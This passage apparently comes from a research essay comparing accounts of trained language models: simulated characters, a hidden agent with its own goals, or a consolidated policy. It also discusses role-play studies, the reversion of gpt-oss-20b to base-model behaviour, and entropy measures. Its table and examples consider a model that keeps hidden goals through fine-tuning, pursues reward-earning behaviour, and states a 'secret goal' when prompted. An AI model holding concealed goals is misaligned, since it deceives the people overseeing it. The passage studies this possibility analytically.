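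| Text outside chat | Like a base model's, perhaps with traces of the Assistant | Like a base model's, because the mechanism developed in chats | Like a base model's, unless the agent has something to gain | The same goals and habits as in chats |
| Brief fine-tuning on ordinary text | Characters return quickly | Characters return quickly | Characters return, but hidden goals may remain | Characters return slowly, because the model must relearn them |
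| Behaviour no human author would show | Only mistakes due to limited ability | Abrupt switches between human-like characters | Pursuit of goals that no character has | Common wherever it earns reward |

**Requests for other characters.** Trained models can play many roles, which is evidence against full consolidation, though they often play them as caricatures. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that reinforcement learning may make models worse at this. When asked to write as a kindergartener, a model trained with RLVR seemed less like one than a model without that training. The paper's explanation is that rewards for correct answers also filter styles, much as they filtered characters in the example of the novice, the student and the expert. The result is consistent with both a barrier and consolidation. A more informative test would check whether a model playing a child also reasons like one,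 or solves the problem like an expert and then simplifies the wording.

VentureBeat (2025) reports that Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell Tech and Meta, tried to turn OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20b back into a base model. After he briefly fine-tuned a small part of the network on ordinary web text, the model wrote freely again and no longer reasoned step by step by default. It sometimes still acted like a polite chatbot when the prompt looked like a chat.

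Such quick recovery suggests that the training had suppressed the ability to write ordinary text without destroying it. The new model could also reproduce passages from three of six books, which it is unlikely to have learned from the small amount of new text. Neither result tests whether the model can still play the base model's range of characters. OpenAI has not released the original base model, so Morris could not check how much of its range had returned. The fine-tuning may also have taught the model some of that range instead of restoring it.

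Assistants make some strange mistakes that no human author would make. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was wrong, then apologised and said it was right. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and failed, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water may write a scientist who gets it wrong.

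It is reasonable to explain a mistake as the model playing a character badly, but that defence could excuse almost any odd behaviour. Strange behaviour that reliably earns reward would be harder to explain this way. Even then, researchers would have to show that no fictional AI in the pretraining text behaves that way. For example, when Claude Opus 4 continued a reply whose opening words, written by someone else, mentioned a secret goal, it said the goal was to make paperclips, which is familiar from stories about dangerous AI.

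### Why entropy figures can't decide between the views

Low entropy fits every column of the table, because a simulated character, a hidden agent and a consolidated policy can all have fixed habits. High entropy is just as ambiguous, since it may reflect only varied wording.

Policy entropy is also too coarse to detect the loss of characters. The variety that comes from having several characters is the mutual information between character and answer, which can't exceed the entropy of the choice of character. Suppose a model picks one of 1,000 equally likely characters and then writes 500 tokens. The choice of character adds at most 6.9 nats (ln 1,000) to the entropy of the whole answer, or 0.014 nats per token.

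In the run that Xu and colleagues tracked, policy entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero. Going from 1,000 characters to one would account for less than 6% of that drop, unless the remaining character was also more predictable than the others. The rest would have to come from the model becoming more certain about what a given character would say. A model could therefore lose 999 of its 1,000 characters and its entropy curve would barely change.
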